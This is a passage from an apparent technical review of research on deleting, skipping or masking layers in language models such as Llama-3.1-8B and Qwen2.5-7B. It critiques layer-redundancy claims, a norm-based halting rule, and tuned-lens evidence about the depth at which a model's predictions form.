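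He and colleagues also blame the softmax step. If the deletion changes the logit of token $i$ by $\Delta z_i$, the output distribution moves from $p$ to $q$ by approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{i \sim p}(\Delta z_i)}{2T^2}$$

where $T$ is the sampling temperature. The formula describes the size of the shift well, but softmax preserves the order of the logits and so can't change the top token. It matters when the model samples at random. The number of competing tokens and the number of steps probably explain more of the gap between choosing and writing.

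### MMLU with one layer missing

Song and colleagues found that, for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy under both likelihood methods fell mainly when they deleted one of the earliest layers. Under free generation, deleting middle and deeper layers also reduced accuracy substantially. The scoring method alone can therefore change which layers look necessary.

The generation result is not enough to support Song and colleagues' interpretation that multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency need the whole depth of the network. In the harness's generation variant, the model only has to produce the answer letter. If Song and colleagues used this variant, a correct response could be a single token, which leaves little room for multi-step reasoning unless the model writes out its reasoning first. Some deletions may only have stopped the model from writing a letter in the expected form.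 Counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones would show how much of the drop this explains.

### From common sense to arithmetic

The other experiments in the paper vary the task. The table gives drops in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Model | Scoring | Largest drop | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama-3.1-8B | likelihood | 0.3 | early layers |
| MathQA | Llama-3.1-8B | likelihood | 0.06 | early layers, with some loss into the middle |
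| Key-value retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | likelihood | 0.8 | first few layers |
| Key-value retrieval | LLaMA-1 7B | likelihood | 0.6 | first two layers, with smaller drops at 8 and 10 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | generation | over 0.5 | several layers, including 6, 23 and 35 |

In key-value retrieval, the model has to find the value that belongs to a given key. Llama-3.1-8B stayed nearly perfect at this when any single layer after the first few was deleted. Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval ability lies mainly in the early layers. But deleting the first layer also ruins a model's predictions on ordinary text, so a large drop there is not evidence about retrieval in particular.

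LLaMA-1 7B also lost some accuracy when middle layers were missing. Song and colleagues attribute this to its smaller size, but it has 7 billion parameters and the other model has 8 billion, so differences in training seem a more likely cause.

Accuracy losses on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math word problems, were spread over more layers than those on HellaSwag, but the largest was only a fifth as big. The model may have been weak at MathQA to begin with and had little accuracy to lose.

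The comparison of open-book and closed-book questions is better controlled. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from OpenBookQA, a science benchmark, with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. With the evidence, it scored higher, and its score fell less after almost every layer deletion. The difference was largest for middle and deeper layers. A plausible explanation is that some of these layers help to recall facts, which the model doesn't need to do when the prompt contains them. If so, a layer's importance depends on what the prompt supplies, even when the question and the scoring stay the same.

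On GSM8K, middle and deep layers mattered in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen3-8B, whether its thinking mode was on or off. Giving Qwen3-8B four worked examples instead of one raised its accuracy, but deleting layers still caused sharp drops. Song and colleagues describe the sensitive layers as middle to deep, though one of them, layer 6, is rather early. Another, layer 35, is Qwen3-8B's last and feeds the output step directly, so deleting it could garble any written answer, whether or not the task involves reasoning.

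### Separating the arithmetic from the writing

A task with written answers but no arithmetic helps separate the two explanations. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) had models write answers to TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, as well as GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. Accuracy on the mathematics fell by 60–80% when the critical layers were missing (layer 23 in Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 15 and 18 in Llama-3.1-8B). On TriviaQA, the largest drop was only 10–30%.

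The models without these layers still wrote fluently. Without layer 23, Qwen2.5-7B correctly calculated that a reader covers 0.4 pages per minute, then divided 120 by 0.4 and got 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama-3.1-8B set up the same problem sensibly but computed 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5.

A trivia answer is much shorter than a worked solution, so length could still explain part of the difference. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) include a task with longer answers, summarizing news articles, in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They deleted single layers from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models still summarized well unless the deletion broke text generation in general, but deleting particular layers sharply lowered their scores on GSM8K and a coding test.

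They also tested arithmetic without having the model write out a solution. Their prompts had the form "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and they compared the model's probabilities for the ten digits as the first token of the answer. Across 200 such problems, deleting layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut accuracy substantially. The losses corresponded to those on GSM8K, which suggests that many of the model's failures on GSM8K were arithmetic errors.

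| | A program compares a few candidates | The model writes an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, common sense, summaries | MMLU, HellaSwag: large drops mainly for early layers | TriviaQA: 10–30% at most; XSum: mostly stable |
| Arithmetic | First digit of a sum: substantial drops for middle layers of Llama | GSM8K: drops of 60–80% at critical layers |

Together these results show that the task has an effect that doesn't depend on the scoring. MathQA fits this pattern poorly, because it is a mathematics task scored by likelihood but shows only small drops. The model has to choose the answer to a whole word problem without writing out any working, so the test may be too hard to reveal much.

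Writing code similarly depends on particular layers. When Shrestha and colleagues deleted layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model closed its parentheses wrongly far more often. Deleting a layer can also cause damage that doesn't lower task scores. Without layer 24, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave valid answers but then kept rambling, and its scores did not drop.

### Single attention heads

An attention sublayer has several heads that run in parallel, each comparing tokens in its own way. Removing heads one at a time can show whether a few account for a layer's effect. In layer 8 of LLaMA-1 7B, Song and colleagues found several heads whose removal lowered key-value retrieval by up to 0.05. In layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, removing certain heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 0.6, while removing most of the others had almost no effect.

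Song and colleagues use the term "reasoning heads" for attention heads whose removal lowers GSM8K scores as much as deleting a whole layer does. These heads sit in the last layer, so the model may need them to write any answer at all, and GSM8K alone can't show whether they matter for reasoning in particular. Removing the same heads and testing the model on TriviaQA, which mainly tests factual recall, would help.

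Multiple-choice accuracy can depend on a few heads too. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), Bick, Xing and Gu removed just one or two heads from Llama-3.1-8B, and MMLU accuracy fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. They use MMLU here as a test of retrieval from the prompt, presumably because the model has to match its answer to one of the listed options, even though it only has to return a letter. The result seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that likelihood-scored MMLU depends mainly on the earliest layers, since deleting a layer also deletes its heads.

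### Distilled reasoning models

Song and colleagues state in their introduction that distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, spreads reasoning capacity more evenly over the layers and makes the model more robust to deletion. Their GSM8K results support this only weakly. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by training it on text written by the larger model R1. Both models lost 0.6 or more when some shallow or middle layers were missing, and the distilled one was only slightly more robust in the deeper layers. These results also fit poorly with the abstract's statement that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers.

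The head removals in the distilled model provide even weaker evidence. The largest drops in accuracy from removing a head were about 0.03 in layer 12, 0.015 in layer 18 and 0.008 in layer 30. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a drop of 0.008 is about 11 problems. When many heads are tested, the worst result could easily be that much lower by chance.

Song and colleagues then swapped weights instead of deleting them. When they replaced the attention output matrix in one distilled layer with the one from the original model, accuracy fell by up to 0.06, mostly for early and middle layers. When they made these replacements cumulatively, layer by layer, accuracy fell by up to 0.4 after the first few and then settled towards the original model's level. These swaps test where distillation made useful changes. They can't show which layers the model needs, because a layer that distillation hardly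 changed may still be essential.

Nepal and colleagues tested this more broadly, with base, instruction-tuned, distilled and reinforcement-learning versions of both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The critical layers for mathematics were the same in all four versions of each model, which is fairly strong evidence that distillation does not move reasoning to other layers. Removal results from a base model are therefore a reasonable guide to which layers its instruction-tuned version needs, at least for mathematics in these two families.

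### Long reasoning and larger cuts

Reasoning models produce the longest answers and may write thousands of tokens before reaching a result. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and from s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned for long reasoning. They used three methods: removing the layers with the lowest Block Influence, removing the deepest layers, and merging neighbouring layers.

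The paper's introduction describes a collapse on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, after the removal of a single layer from Qwen3-8B, but the detailed results are milder. With one layer missing, Qwen3-8B still improved with a larger budget of thinking tokens, and on a set of graduate-level science questions it came close to the full model or slightly surpassed it. At 8,192 tokens, it solved 48% of the AIME24 problems, averaged over the three methods. With two or three layers missing, accuracy dropped sharply and longer thinking no longer helped much. s1.1-7B was more sensitive to layer removal. Deleting almost any one of its layers lowered its AIME24 score, although a single problem accounts for 3.3 points of that score.

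Many of the damaged models got stuck in loops, which Wang and colleagues defined as repeating some 30-token sequence at least ten times in an answer. When layers were chosen by Block Influence, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that looped rose from 10% to 40% after one removal and to 100% after two. Fine-tuning on worked solutions brought this share close to zero but did not restore the lost accuracy, so the loops were probably more a symptom of the damage than its cause.

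Larger cuts also widen the gap between scoring methods. He and colleagues removed either eight attention sublayers or eight MLP sublayers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, without retraining:

| Test | Answer | Full model | 8 attention sublayers removed | 8 MLP sublayers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | chosen | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Average of five multiple-choice tests | chosen | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
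| NQ-Open (factual questions) | written | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | written | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

The model without eight MLP sublayers kept 95% of its MMLU score but solved no GSM8K problems. It also lost almost all of its ability to write answers to factual questions. Factual recall was robust to single deletions in the experiments of Nepal and colleagues, but that robustness doesn't extend to cuts of this size.

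Retraining restores only part of the accuracy lost on GSM8K. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from three instruction-tuned models, then trained all the remaining weights on the full models' solutions to GSM8K training problems. Retraining raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the full model, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% for the full model. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3% after retraining, compared with 46.1% for the full model.

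### Redundancy under a stricter test

The 2024 claims that a model can lose a quarter to a half of its layers with little loss of accuracy hold mainly for tests like MMLU, in which a program compares a few candidate answers. When models have to write out mathematics or code, they perform much worse after such cuts, even if they are retrained.

Narrower claims about which layers are unnecessary hold up better. Some early layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and some deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can be removed one at a time with minimal effect on written answers. Removing attention sublayers also seems to do less harm than removing MLP sublayers. *Hopscotch* (Eyceoz, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) skipped four attention sublayers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with a loss of less than 2%, though it chose the sublayers for each task and trained scaling factors to compensate. Without such compensation,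 removing eight attention sublayers lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score by a quarter.

A claim that a layer is redundant also has to specify the task. Judged on TriviaQA alone, layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B would look largely dispensable, but the model can't do arithmetic reliably without it.

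## Which layers does a norm-based rule mark as unused in instruction-tuned models?

Deleting a layer removes it for every token, so it can't show whether the model needs that layer for some tokens and not others. A halting rule can, because it decides separately for each token at each layer. In *Void in Language Models*, Shemiranifar applies a simple halting rule to three instruction-tuned models. The rule measures how much each layer lengthens a token's vector and marks the layer as a "void" for that token if the increase is too small. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used only about 30% of its layers on MMLU, and it scored two points higher with the voids masked than with every layer active.

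This is surprising because when Goel and colleagues skipped six of the same model's 28 layers, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to 4%. Part of the difference must come from the tests, since MMLU requires only a letter as an answer. Whether that explains all of it depends on what the rule measures and what the mask does.

### L2 Adaptive Computation

The rule's full name is L2 Adaptive Computation (LAC). Shemiranifar and Mostafa Dehghani introduced it in 2023. They wanted to save computation without the trained halting unit and extra training objective term that Graves's method needs. They reported that LAC matched the best existing methods on a complex synthetic task and made image classifiers more accurate and more efficient. The 2025 study instead uses LAC to trace which layers a trained language model uses.

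Let $h_0$ be a token's embedding and $h_t$ its vector after the $t$-th layer, counting layers from 1. The rule first computes how much layer $t$ changed the vector's length:

$$\delta_t = \lVert h_t\rVert_2 - \lVert h_{t-1}\rVert_2$$

It then compares this change with a halting threshold that depends on all the changes so far, $\Delta_t = \{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_t\}$:

$$\lambda_t = \alpha\,(\max \Delta_t - \min \Delta_t)$$

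Layer $t$ is a void for this token if $\delta_t < \lambda_t$. The experimenter chooses $\alpha$, and the main results use 0.8. Suppose a token's vector starts at length 10 and has lengths 14, 15, 15.5, 18 and 30 after five layers:

| Layer | Length | Change $\delta_t$ | Largest minus smallest change | Threshold $\lambda_t$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 0 | used |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 | void |
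| 3 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | void |
| 4 | 18 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | void |
| 5 | 30 | 12 | 11.5 | 9.2 | used |

The example assumes that skipping a layer leaves the later lengths unchanged. In a real model, masking a layer changes the input to the layers after it, so it may change how much they lengthen the vector.

The first layer counts as used if it lengthens the vector at all, because its threshold is zero. For later layers, the result depends on the order of the changes. If the five changes came in reverse order (12, 2.5, 0.5, 1, 4), only the first layer would count as used, and the layer that adds 4, which is used in the original order, would be a void.

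In the example, layer 5 counts as used after three voids in a row, so this kind of halting has to be temporary. It seems to be temporary in the experiments too, because Shemiranifar finds the lowest usage in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If a token could never resume after its first void, the share of tokens using a layer could never rise with depth.

Shemiranifar hopes that later implementations will skip voids instead of masking them. That would require a different rule from the study's, one that predicts a void before the layer runs, perhaps from the previous layers or the previous token.

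### Results on three models

The study covers Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, with 32 layers each, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 28. The tests are MMLU, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each). For each test, Shemiranifar compared the full model with a version in which a mask set the activations of voids to zero. The study's abstract highlights two gains:

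| Model | Test | Full model | Voids masked | Layers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU, without worked examples | 69.24 | 71.29 | about 30% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | GPQA Diamond | 13.88 | 18.36 | about 70% |

Thirty percent of Qwen's layers is between eight and nine layers, and 70% of Mistral's is between 22 and 23. These are averages, and the layers differ from token to token. Shemiranifar concludes that models don't use all their layers equally and that masking voids can improve performance on certain tasks.

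Shemiranifar also compares the labels from prompt processing with those from response generation and finds that the two phases activate different layers. Shemiranifar interprets this as a sign that models allocate computation according to the task.

However, the phase itself is unlikely to cause the difference, because a transformer does the same computation for a token in either phase. If it writes a sentence and then receives the same text as part of a prompt, the vectors for that sentence will be the same apart from rounding. The labels should be the same too, provided the mask also treats the earlier tokens in the same way. The difference probably comes from the tokens, since a prompt contains instructions, a question, answer options and formatting markers, while the response consists of text to which the model assigned high probability. This would be easy to check by feeding each response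 back in as part of a prompt and comparing the labels.

The models also differ, and Qwen's middle layers have notably low usage. Shemiranifar supports this finding by plotting the vector's length at each layer and observing that the rarely used layers change it little. This is circular, because the rule defines a void by its small change in length. The plots confirm that the rule was applied as described, but they are not independent evidence that the layers are unimportant.

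### What a change in length measures

When a layer adds an update $u$ to a vector $h$, the new length depends on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\lVert h+u\rVert_2^2 = \lVert h\rVert_2^2 + 2\,\lVert h\rVert_2\lVert u\rVert_2\cos\theta + \lVert u\rVert_2^2$$

For an update much shorter than the vector, the change in length is approximately

$$\delta \approx \lVert u\rVert_2\cos\theta + \frac{\lVert u\rVert_2^2\sin^2\theta}{2\lVert h\rVert_2}$$

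The first term is usually much larger than the second, so the rule mostly measures how far the update points in the direction the vector already has. Take an update of length 3 and a vector of length 20:

| Cosine between update and vector | Change in length | Turn of the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.00 | 0° |
| 0.5 | +1.66 | 6.9° |
| 0 | +0.22 | 8.5° |
| −0.075 | 0.00 | 8.6° |
| −1 | −3.00 | 0° |

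The update that turns the vector the most doesn't change its length. Under Csordás and colleagues' interpretation of this cosine, the rule favours layers that strengthen what is already in the residual stream, gives little weight to layers that write something new, and never counts a layer as used for erasing something.

In a more extreme case, a layer turns the vector (5, 0) into (0, 5). It replaces everything the vector contained, and its update is longer than the vector itself, but the vector's length doesn't change. The rule marks such a layer as a void if any earlier layer has changed the length. The toy model from the first section, with the answers "yes" and "no", contains a layer like this. At $\alpha = 0.8$ the rule marks only one of the model's six layers as a void, the layer whose removal flips the answer.

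The rule always marks layers that shorten the vector as voids, because their $\delta_t$ is negative and the threshold is never negative. Taking the absolute value of each $\delta_t$ would let a layer count as used for shortening the vector, though a layer that only rotates the vector would still score zero. Taking the absolute value of $\max\Delta_t - \min\Delta_t$ would change nothing, because that difference can't be negative.

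Vector length is also an odd measure of layer use in a pre-norm model, because the sublayers and the output step work on a rescaled copy of the vector. If the last layer doubled the vector's length without changing its direction, the rule would probably count the layer as used, even though the output probabilities would stay the same.

In earlier layers, length matters indirectly, because a longer vector is harder for later updates to turn. This makes the labels hard to interpret. If every layer of a 32-layer model adds an update of length 1 perpendicular to the current vector, starting from a vector of length 1, the lengths are 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 and so on, with each increase smaller than the last. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the rule counts the first six layers as used and the other 26 as voids, even though all the updates are equally long. If every layer instead turns the vector by 10 degrees with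 a perpendicular update, the length grows by about 1.5% per layer. Each increase is then larger than the last, and the rule counts all 32 layers as used. Whether the rule labels a layer a void therefore depends on how the vector's length grows across the whole model, as well as on what that layer does.

### How the vector's length changes with depth

The low usage of Qwen's middle layers is roughly what the growth of the residual stream alone would produce. Goel and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5 the stream's length stays fairly stable through the first 60–70% of the layers and then rises steeply. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, found a similar pattern in the newer Qwen3 models, where the length stays low and stable until about the last quarter of the layers. If the rule counted the first layer of a 28-layer model and all of the last seven, usage would be 8 of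 28, or 29%. The match to the reported 30% could be a coincidence, since not every late layer necessarily passes the threshold, but it shows that a flat stretch followed by a steep rise is enough to produce usage this low. Steadier growth might similarly explain Mistral's much higher usage.

The flat stretch could still be meaningful if the vector's length indicates how intensely a model is reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues argue. Their argument is the best available case for a rule based on length. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In each layer, they identified the features that were more active when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. These reasoning features were most active in the late layers, where the vectors were also longest. Across layers, the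 rank correlation between length and feature activity was between 0.84 and 0.88 in the four models they tabulated.

Some of that correlation is expected for mathematical reasons. Zhang and colleagues prove that the squared length of a vector approximately equals the sum of its squared feature activities if the autoencoder is accurate and its features are nearly perpendicular. Many groups of features would therefore become more active as the vector gets longer, whether or not they relate to reasoning.

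Their other evidence doesn't have this problem. At layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, vectors were consistently longer when the model reasoned than when it answered directly. Suppressing the tokens with the longest vectors in the late layers also reduced performance more than suppressing random tokens. So length probably carries some information about what the model is doing.

That doesn't validate the void rule, though, because the rule compares changes in length with one another. If reasoning made the vector 50% longer at every layer, all the changes and thresholds would grow by 50% and every label would stay the same. The gap that Zhang and colleagues observed widened in later layers, so reasoning might change some labels in practice, but they did not test the rule. A layer can also contribute to reasoning without lengthening the vector. Deleting layers 15 and 18 of Llama-3.1-8B badly damages its arithmetic,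 and both are near the middle of the model, before the late rise in length that Zhang and colleagues associate with reasoning.

### Tokens with enormous vectors

For a few tokens, one or two layers determine almost all the labels. In many models, some entries of the vector become hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, usually at the first token of the text or at punctuation and words with little meaning. Researchers call these entries massive activations.

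Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these huge values arise. One or two early sublayers write them, the middle of the model passes them along, and one or a few sublayers near the end cancel them by writing the same values with the opposite sign. In Qwen2.5 7B, the MLPs of the fourth and fifth layers write the values, and sublayers in the last two layers cancel them. In Llama 3 8B, the MLP of the last layer cancels them. The sublayers in between typically write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

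The void rule treats these tokens oddly. Suppose a token's vector starts at length 10 and then has lengths 12, 1,000, 1,003, 1,005 and 20:

| Layer | Change $\delta_t$ | Threshold $\lambda_t$ at $\alpha = 0.8$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | used |
| 2 | 988 | 788.8 | used |
| 3 | 3 | 788.8 | void |
| 4 | 2 | 788.8 | void |
| 5 | −985 | 1,578.4 | void |

After layer 2 writes the huge values, no ordinary change is large enough to reach the threshold, so the rule marks every later layer as a void (unused). This includes layer 5, which makes nearly as large a change as layer 2 but in the opposite direction. Masking layer 5 would leave the huge values in the final vector. This hardly matters at the first token of a prompt, where nobody uses the model's prediction, but at a punctuation mark in the middle of a response it could make the model predict the wrong next word.

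The layers that write massive activations may also count as used without doing anything specific to the input. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) replaced these activations with their averages over other texts. Predictions were about as good as before in nearly all the models they tested, so the exact values carry little information about the particular prompt. Since few tokens have massive activations, they probably don't affect average usage much. They could affect it more in prompts than in responses, because they often occur at the first token, which is always in the prompt. This may contribute a little to the reported difference between the two.

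### What the mask removes

The same experiments help settle whether Shemiranifar's mask erases the whole vector or only the layer's update. Owen and colleagues set only the massive activations to zero, at the layer where they first appear. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the base version of one of Shemiranifar's models, this raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.99 to about 26 million. Erasing the whole vector would remove these activations too. Yet Shemiranifar's Mistral model answered science questions better with 30% of its layers masked than with none masked, so the mask almost certainly removes less than the whole vector.

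If masking a layer removes its update, the masked Qwen model answered MMLU questions with about 20 of its 28 updates missing for a typical token. The earlier Qwen models that Gromov and colleagues tested dropped to chance accuracy on MMLU after losing about 20% of their layers, even with some retraining. Choosing layers separately for each token should work better than deleting the same layers for every token, but this would be a very large improvement from a rule that hardly detects changes of direction. Another possible explanation is an error that keeps part of the mask from taking effect, so the model would still run most of its layers normally while usage looked low.

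An example in the study suggests the mask has at least some effect. For each model, Shemiranifar gives one problem from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, that the full model gets wrong and the masked model gets right. The masked Qwen model correctly finds the three values the problem asks for, then breaks off in the middle of its last sentence and repeats the word "three" over and over. Wang and colleagues saw the same kind of loop in reasoning models with missing layers.

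Shemiranifar uses "hallucinations" to mean wrong answers and presents these examples as evidence that masking can correct them, but the evidence is weak. The examples include only one problem per model, and $\alpha$ is 0.98 in two cases and 0.80 in the third. The models also sampled their words at random, so the full model might have answered correctly on a second attempt.

The code should show which reading is right. The main things to check are which tensor the mask multiplies, whether the next layer reads the masked vector, and whether the rule measures the next change in length from the masked or the unmasked vector. Masking every layer after the first is a quick test that doesn't require reading the code. If accuracy stays above chance, the mask is not removing the layers.

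### Are the gains real?

Mistral's improvement on GPQA Diamond is the less convincing of the two. The full model scored 13.88% and the masked one 18.36%, while random guessing among the four options would earn 25%, or about 50 of the 198 questions. Scores this low suggest a problem other than a lack of scientific knowledge, most likely that many responses didn't contain an answer the scoring program could read. GPQA's wrong options are designed to be tempting, which could also push a weak model below 25%, though probably not by this much.

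If unreadable answers are the cause, masking could have raised the score without improving the model's knowledge. If Mistral guessed on every question and the program counted unreadable answers as wrong, scores of 13.88% and 18.36% would mean that about 56% and 73% of its answers were readable. A mask that made responses shorter or more direct could produce such an increase.

The gain is also small, at about nine questions out of 198. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of questions, so they may be averages over several runs. If each score came from a single, independent run, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points, compared with a gain of 4.5.

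Both versions answered the same questions, so the number of answers that changed matters more than this rough estimate. The totals would look the same whether nine answers went from wrong to right and none went the other way, or 25 became right and 16 became wrong. Chance would be an unlikely explanation in the first case, but in the second, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about a fifth of the time.

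Qwen's improvement on MMLU is based on much more data. The full test set has 14,042 questions, so a gain of 2.05 points is about 288 more correct answers. If Shemiranifar used the whole set, the standard error is only about 0.5 points, so random variation between questions is unlikely to explain the gain. Answer format still could. If the full model's accuracy was already 71.29% on the questions where its answer was readable, unreadable answers on 3% of the questions would have lowered its score to about 69.2%.

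After deleting layers, Song and colleagues scored their models both by free generation and by the likelihood of the answer options. Scoring the masked models in both ways would show whether their knowledge improved or only the way they answer.

A replication should publish the response to every question and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Choosing the most probable token at each step, or repeating each test with several random seeds, would reduce the noise from sampling. The replication would also need a comparison in which each token skips as many layers as it does under the norm rule, but with the layers chosen at random or by cosine similarity. Without this comparison, a good score shows only that the model tolerates many missing updates, and the norm rule may be no better than chance at choosing them. The replication could also mask an equal number of the layers that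 the rule counts as used, which should do much more damage than masking the layers it marks as unused.

The replication should also test longer written answers, such as those for GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B needs layer 23 (counting from 0). If the norm rule often marked that layer as a void while the model was solving a problem, and masking it there led to incorrect answers, the label "unactivated" would be wrong for that layer.

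## At what depth can the model's answer be read?

A lens turns a token's vector into a prediction, whereas the void rule tracks only the vector's length. The logit lens does this with the model's own output step, and the tuned lens applies a trained linear correction first. Using either one after every layer shows where the final answer first appears. This doesn't show that the later layers were unnecessary, partly because the answer can change again and partly because some of what a lens shows comes from the lens itself.

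Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to track predictions across the layers of four base models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They describe a pattern they call "Guess-then-Refine", in which early layers predict common words and later layers replace most of them with words that fit the context.

### Common words come first

Gupta and colleagues sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in English Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text, and tokens outside the top 1,000 make up 35–40%. They then cut Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the most probable token at every layer as the model predicted the next token.

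When predictions were read after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about 33% for the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent ranked first in only about 10% of the early readings, but roughly four times as often by the last layer. The other models showed similar trends.

The top token read from an early layer usually changes by the final layer. Gupta and colleagues define a layer's flip rate as the share of its top tokens that differ from the final prediction. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the flip rate was almost 80% when the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens, and close to 100% when it was outside the 1,000 most frequent. Flip rates fell with depth.

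A common token at the first layer is a poor signal for stopping early, because it differs from the final prediction about four times out of five. In 1,000 predictions by Pythia-6.9B, the first layer would show a common token in about 750, and about 150 of these would match the final prediction. Since about 330 of the final predictions would be common tokens, the first layer would already have nearly half of them right. These matches might suggest that the model sometimes finishes after one layer, but a halting rule can use only the early reading, which doesn't distinguish them from the other 600.

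### Parts of speech and multi-token facts

The same problem affects the comparison of parts of speech. For each category, Gupta and colleagues collected 100,000 passages and found the first layer at which the model's final prediction ranked first. Determiners such as "the" reached the top rank at about layer 5 on average in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it at about layer 20. The pattern was similar when they used the last layer at which a token entered the top rank instead of the first, so brief early appearances don't explain it.

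They interpret this as a sign that easier words need less depth. They also point out that determiners, prepositions and punctuation are mostly high-frequency tokens, which suggests a more mundane explanation. If "the" is the default reading at layer 1, it will seem to settle early whenever it is also the final answer. One could test this by comparing contexts in which "the" is almost certain with contexts in which it only narrowly wins. If easier predictions really need less depth, "the" should settle earlier when it is almost certain.

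For factual recall, they used MQuAKE, a dataset of simple facts, with prompts like "The Statue of Liberty is located in". They split the answers by length and kept only those the model got right. The table gives the average layer at which the correct token first reached the top rank:

| Token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One-token answer | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a multi-token answer | 25 | 25 |
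| First, second and third tokens of a three-token answer | 27, 20, 12 | |

The later tokens are easier because the earlier ones make them predictable. After "New York", predicting "City" takes little knowledge of statues. The averages come from different sets of prompts. For two-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token's average covers 353 prompts and the second's covers 2,085. This difference probably doesn't create the effect, because the smaller set should contain the facts the model has learned best, and its tokens still appear at later layers.

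It is less clear why the first token of a long answer needs more depth than a one-token answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. Another possibility is that one-token names tend to be common and therefore easier to recall. Gupta and colleagues also used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to pick out wrong answers that still named a fact, such as "New York" for the capital of the United States. The later tokens of these answers again appeared at earlier layers than the first, but long answers no longer needed more depth than one-token answers. This gives some reason to doubt the anticipation account, because a wrong two-token name should require as much anticipation as a right one.

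Gupta and colleagues support both case studies with what they call early-exit experiments, which measure how often a layer's top token matches the final prediction. At layer 10, the match rate was about twice as high for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. In multi-token facts, the early layers also had a much higher match rate for the later tokens of an answer. These experiments use the same tuned lens, so they don't check it independently. They also compare predictions one position at a time, so they can't show what happens when a model continues from its own early exits.

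### Multiple choice and a check without the lens

On tests with fixed options, the valid options rise to the top first, and the model chooses among them in later layers. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four worked examples, followed by a question from MMLU or from tests of sentiment, logical inference and paraphrase. In Pythia-6.9B, the valid options reached the top ranks within the first half of the layers. On MMLU, the leading letter then kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment test, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. Stopping halfway would therefore usually produce a valid answer, but often not the one the full model gives. Base models of this age and size tend to score near chance on MMLU, so the switching may be more noise than deliberation.

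Activation patching tests the two-step account without a lens. The experimenter copies a vector from one run of the model into another and observes how the output changes. Gupta and colleagues had Pythia-6.9B judge the sentiment of a sentence, copied the vector at the answer position, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one.

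They then used the tuned lens to predict the depth of this change, taking the first layer where the top-ranked tokens were all valid options (the top four for MMLU and the top two for sentiment). The predictions matched the measured depth well for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. For Llama3-8B, the newest of the four models, the prediction was too late because the top ranks kept including "neutral", which was not an option, or a lower-case version of an option letter.

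The patching result is good evidence that the vector already determines the kind of answer by the middle of the model, but it doesn't show at which layer the vector determines the specific option. Patching between two MMLU questions with different correct letters would show this, because the model's output should start to switch to the letter from the source question at that layer.

### How much of the reading comes from the lens?

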